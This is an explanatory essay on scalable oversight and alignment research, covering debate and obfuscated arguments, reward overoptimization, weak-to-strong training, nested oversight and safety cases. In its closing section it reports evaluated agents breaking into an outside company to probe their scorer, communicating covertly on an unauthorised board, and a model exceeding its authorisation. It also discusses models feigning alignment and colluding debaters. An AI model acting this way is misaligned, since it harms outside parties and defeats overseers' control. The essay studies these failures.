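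Redwood Research had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury. In September 2022 it wrote that the project had fallen well short of this and that its first announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes, one of the researchers had found a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Redwood suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries.

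Redwood did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work. The classifier was small and often failed because it did not understand a sentence, whereas the worst failures of a capable AI, such as breaking into a data centre, would require skill. These failures differ in type as well as severity, so Redwood recommended tasks in which only a competent model can cause the failure.

Engineers usually assume that they can examine what they are building and try again if it breaks. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, gives the example of the Apollo programme, whose engineers tested parts under extreme conditions until the parts stopped failing. He doubts that either assumption holds for AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Researchers can run repeated trials on a stand-in, but those trials don't test the system itself. Shimi also warns that a capable system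 may exploit whatever a simplified test leaves out, much as an attacker can learn a computer's secrets from its power consumption, which a mathematical model of the software ignores.

### Debate between models

Debate is a useful case because researchers have studied it through proofs and through experiments with people and AI models. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise an AI whose answers people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person judges which has the better case, and training rewards the winner.

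Suppose one debater gives a false total for a million numbers. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves, at least one of which must also be false, and picks a false one. They then divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single number remains, and the judge only has to look it up.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if the number of rounds can be polynomial in the length of the question, a debate can settle exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge working alone in polynomial time can probably settle far fewer. But the debate result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and the paper argues that research on such methods should focus on what the debaters can learn.

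The 2018 paper also tested the idea with a small image classifier as the judge. The classifier received only six pixels of a handwritten digit, while two debaters saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier's accuracy was 89% when the debaters chose the pixels and 59% when the pixels were random.

Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano then used people as both debaters and judges. Some of the problems they found could be fixed. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning later, depending on the reply. With AI debaters, the opponent can prevent this by questioning a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which has no access to what was said afterwards.

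The most serious problem, which had no fix, was the obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano use this term in *Debate update* for an argument that contains a fatal error but is so complicated that it is very hard to say where the error is. They report that a dishonest debater can often make one.

Consider, for example, a number of about 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody can find its factors in any reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because none of the roughly 10³⁰⁰ candidate factors divides it. The debater splits the candidates into 1,000 ranges and claims that each contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which, so the honest debater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. Splitting the chosen range again in each round leads to a single number after about 100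 rounds. That number will almost certainly not be a factor, so it will seem to the judge that the false argument has survived every challenge.

Here the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead, but there may be no such test for whether a plan is safe. The honest debater also can't win just by insisting that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could make the same objection to a correct argument. The theorem does not reveal this problem because it assumes perfect debaters, who could find the factors.

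### Two repairs and what they assume

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate in which the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. The honest debater must be able to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this argument may be far too long even if the AI's calculation is short. For example, if the argument's length is the cube of the calculation's, a calculation of a million steps becomes an argument of 10¹⁸ steps. Debaters can avoid writing it all out by repeatedly splitting the problem into simpler ones, but this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

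*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the second debater's task. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the second debater, called the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example with the large number, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor and still deny that all 1,000 ranges are free of factors. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it cannot improve on these estimates.

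The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on very small differences in the probabilities of its steps. For example, if an argument has 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is about 90% when each step is 99.9% likely to be right, but only 37% when each is 99% likely. If neither debater can tell 99% from 99.9%, the argument is not stable. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

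The rule is cautious, but it may reject many useful answers, and nobody knows how many important truths have stable arguments. The proof also does not show that training will produce debaters who play the winning strategies, or that the judge will be right about the smallest claims.

Experiments have been fairly encouraging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews three that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In the first experiment, by Julian Michael and colleagues, human judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. The debaters' main advantage over the judge there was access to a text that the judge could not read. They could quote from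 it, which is easier than explaining reasoning that the judge cannot follow.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to the intended use. It reports that debate helps a weaker model give better reward labels to a stronger model's answers. The weaker model still stands in for a human judge, and the stronger model for a system beyond human ability.

### Scaling studies

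Researchers can measure how an alignment method changes with scale by repeating an experiment with models of several sizes. Leo Gao and colleagues did this for training on a learned reward. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then measured how the large model's score changed as a system optimised a small model's score. Their experiments showed that training on a learned reward helps only up to a point.

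One way to optimise is to write n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The distance d from the original model is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable the chosen answers have become. For this method the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

which peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the best choice is about 148 answers, with a score of 1.00. Ten answers give 0.83, and 20,000 give only 0.76. For reinforcement learning, the curve was R = d(α − β ln d). The constants changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, so researchers could estimate how much optimisation a larger one would tolerate. But the "true" score came from another model, so these experiments could not reveal mistakes that people make and that model does not.

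In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the opposite problem, in which a weak supervisor trains a stronger model. They fine-tuned strong models on labels from weak ones and measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

(score with weak labels − weak supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − weak supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered 50% of the gap between 60% and 90%. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it, and nearly 80% when the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. The usual training recovered much less when the task was to predict which answers people would prefer.

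Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why people might do worse as supervisors of superhuman models. GPT-4's training data already included many human examples of the tasks, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work. A much stronger model might also be better at predicting human errors, and so learn to repeat them.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. A player rated g points below an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(g/400)), or about 9% for a gap of 400. If the rules give the overseer an advantage worth a points, g − a replaces g in the formula.

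They also asked whether it helps to divide the gap, so that a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. If the gap is 400 and each overseer's advantage is also worth 400, a single overseer succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100, each step is more likely to succeed, but the chance that all four do falls to 52%.

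In four games between language models, the best way of dividing a 400-point gap gave success rates of 52% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10% for finding backdoors hidden in code and 9.4% for a war game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that all the rates fell as the overseen system became stronger. Even the rate for debate would be far too low if one failure could be catastrophic. However, the figures come from particular games, and a developer could combine several checks or change the rules.

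Newer methods are designed not to rely on the judge alone. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a way to restrict an AI agent's actions during use, with statistical guarantees calibrated on data. Such guarantees generally hold only if the calibration data resemble later cases.

Whether any of these curves will continue depends on why the models behave well. A model may behave well in tests because training gave it the intended goals, or because it recognises the tests and expects a penalty for bad behaviour. Both could produce the same curve until a model of the second kind finds an opportunity to misbehave that the tests did not include. Christiano, who directs the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes this point in his 2026 post *Returning to ARC*. He thinks an AI with ambitious goals of its own might look more aligned than current systems, because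 looking aligned would help it get deployed.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more hopeful. It says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if the rate of failures halves while the harm from each one triples, the expected harm still rises by half. The graphs illustrate the writer's intuitions and are not a forecast based on measurements.

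### Calculating failures instead of waiting for them

Researchers at ARC want to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a network's internal workings, without needing an example of that behaviour. Similarly, someone who understands the mechanism of a lock with nine ten-digit dials can work out that it opens for one combination in a billion, even though 1,000 random tries would almost certainly all fail.

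ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network from its weights. It is more efficient, on average across networks with random weights, than running the network on sample inputs. Trained networks are harder because their weights are far from random, and ARC does not yet fully understand how to identify and use the structure in those weights in any non-trivial example.

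Cryptography also presents an obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code except its output for each input. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, examining the finished network might not reveal how it works. ARC therefore plans to follow the training process and record each structure as it forms.

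In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If ARC succeeds, developers could predict some failures that have never occurred. They would still need the model's weights, so they could not use ARC's methods to test a system before training it.

### Failures that several methods share

Developers can also combine methods, so that one may work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) calculate that if ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but still 10% if the methods always fail together.

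A small shared risk is enough to remove most of the benefit. Suppose a condition that defeats all ten methods has a 1% chance of occurring, and the methods otherwise fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then just over 1%, about 100 million times higher than if their failures were fully independent.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, including sudden jumps in ability, early deception by the model, and collusion between AI systems. They judged that human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share nearly all their weaknesses. These are also the methods that fit most easily into current training. Every method except Scientist AI could fail if a model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own,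 and Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than its competitors for some time.

Dung and Mai also suggest combining debate with representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In their table, the only weakness the two methods clearly share is dangerous generalisation. But a method can avoid a weakness without protecting another method from it. Representation engineering avoids collusion because it does not need a second AI, but that does not stop two debaters from colluding. When they do, the combination is safe only if representation engineering is sufficient by itself.

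The ratings are theoretical judgements that Dung and Mai call exploratory, and some are inconsistent with their text. Iterated amplification, for example, builds answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones. Dung and Mai rate it in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Christiano similarly argues that many methods for preventing malicious behaviour may stop working at about the same time, because they depend on people being able to recognise such behaviour when someone points it out. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He adds that developers could still fail in the other 70–80% of cases by applying adequate methods badly.

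### What the tests of 2026 found

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

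People had predicted this general kind of failure. In Christiano's story about the cameras, an AI interferes with the process that evaluates it, and *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* argues that rewards alone cannot rule out an AI that aims at the reward process. But nobody could have worked out from these arguments which model would do this, when, or how many agents would take part. Supposedly isolated agents had also exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files on an unauthorised board, which people discovered only by running the agents and examining the records.

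The attack also shows that testing the real system can be dangerous, since the agents were still under evaluation when they harmed an outside company. A test of a more capable system needs barriers that work against it, and developers have to judge beforehand whether they will.

Testing can still prevent a bad release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Developers had long known that a model might exceed its instructions, but they could find out that this one did so too often only by testing it after training.

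The same month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another incident. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI has proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers must write down their assumptions in it, so others can look for the weakest.

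Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for an AI that does research inside an AI company and has learned through debate to be honest. It rests on four claims:

- The AI has become good at debate.
- An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest during use.
- The company can tolerate some errors.

Developers can test the first claim fairly directly. The second depends on whether honest debaters can defeat obfuscated arguments, and the third on whether good behaviour in training continues in new situations. The fourth is about the company, and it would be false if a single error could be irreversible.

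A safety case for further training also has to cover a model that does not exist yet. Developers can extrapolate less far by pausing training to make a new case after each small increase in ability. But then every case has to be right, just as every step has to succeed when a chain of models oversees a stronger one.
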